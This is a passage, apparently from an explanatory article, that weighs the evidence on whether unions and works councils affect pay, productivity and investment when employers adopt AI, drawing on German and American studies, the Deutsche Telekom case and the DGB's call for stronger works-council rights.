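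On pay and productivity, the DGB cites a study of industrial robots by the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre. Three years after automation, incomes were 10 per cent higher and productivity was 30 per cent higher in establishments with a works council than in those without one. These findings may not apply to chatbots in offices. Better-run companies may also be more likely to have a works council, which could explain some of the differences.

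None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a union or works council on generative AI. Economists have come closer to isolating the effects of unions on other outcomes. John DiNardo and David Lee compared American workplaces where unions narrowly won recognition votes in the 1980s and 1990s with workplaces where they narrowly lost. The result of such a close vote is nearly random, so the two groups should have been alike beforehand. They found little effect on wages, employment or whether the business survived. Researchers could study AI adoption in the same way, but they would need many close votes, and a union that wins a vote must still negotiate an AI clause.

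### Do limits on AI drive work away?

Economists have a standard argument for why unions might discourage investment. Suppose an AI system would cost a publisher $1 million and save it $1.3 million. If the union can claim half the savings once the publisher has paid for the system, the publisher keeps $650,000 and loses $350,000 overall. A publisher that expects this will not buy the system, or will install it at an office without a union.

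Some evidence supports the general argument. In a 2004 review of American studies, the economist Barry Hirsch concluded that unionised companies tended to invest less in equipment and research than comparable non-union ones. But those studies predate generative AI, and they measured the overall effect of having a union, including on pay, so they provide little evidence about a clause that requires 60 days' notice. The problem is also smaller when a company rents software by the month, because it can cancel the subscription.

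If the union and the publisher bargain before the purchase, they can divide the $300,000 net gain and both come out ahead. This is a reason to bargain before deployment, as at ZeniMax, rather than leave the dispute to an arbitrator a year later. The argument is weaker when the savings come from dismissing the union's own members, because half of the gain may not make up for their lost wages.

Employers can also avoid an AI clause by moving work to a contractor without one. Such contractors are easy to find, since only 11.2 per cent of American workers, and 1.1 per cent of those in finance, had union representation in 2025. Companies can send work overseas too, as Google and Accenture did soon after one team began organising. Industry-wide agreements like Hollywood's reduce this risk much more than an agreement at a single newspaper does.

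### Does involving workers make AI work better?

The opposite argument is that employees know which tasks a tool handles badly and use it more willingly if they trust the company not to dismiss them. The DGB cites researchers who found that AI-related layoffs led remaining staff to avoid AI tools or deliberately slow their introduction. If this reaction is common, a promise of job security could offset part of its cost.

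Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents Deutsche Telekom, the usual example, as evidence that collective bargaining can encourage employers to use AI to complement workers' skills instead of replacing them. Telekom and its group works council signed a manifesto under which AI must not harm employees' health, safety or fundamental rights. In a survey by the union ver.di, 66 per cent of Telekom staff said they had taken relevant training in the past year.

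One large company with strong employee representation is not enough evidence of what would happen elsewhere. Most employees may not feel consulted even where they have a legal right to be. In the same survey of more than 13,000 people in Germany's information and communications industry, only 5 per cent said they had substantial influence over how AI was introduced at their workplace. Some of the others may have had a works council negotiating for them, but they evidently felt little benefit from it.

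Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30000 Union Workers* concludes from its case studies that unions may be unable to stop AI tools but can help govern them. In one case, neither side knew how the employer would use AI or what the risks were, which helped the union present early protections as good for both. An employer that has already planned its savings from AI would presumably be harder to persuade.

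The DGB accepts that the best-known German examples, including Telekom, IBM and Bosch, succeeded because those employers chose to cooperate out of self-interest, and that their methods have not spread widely. It wants Parliament to strengthen works councils' rights over AI so that cooperation depends less on the employer's goodwill.
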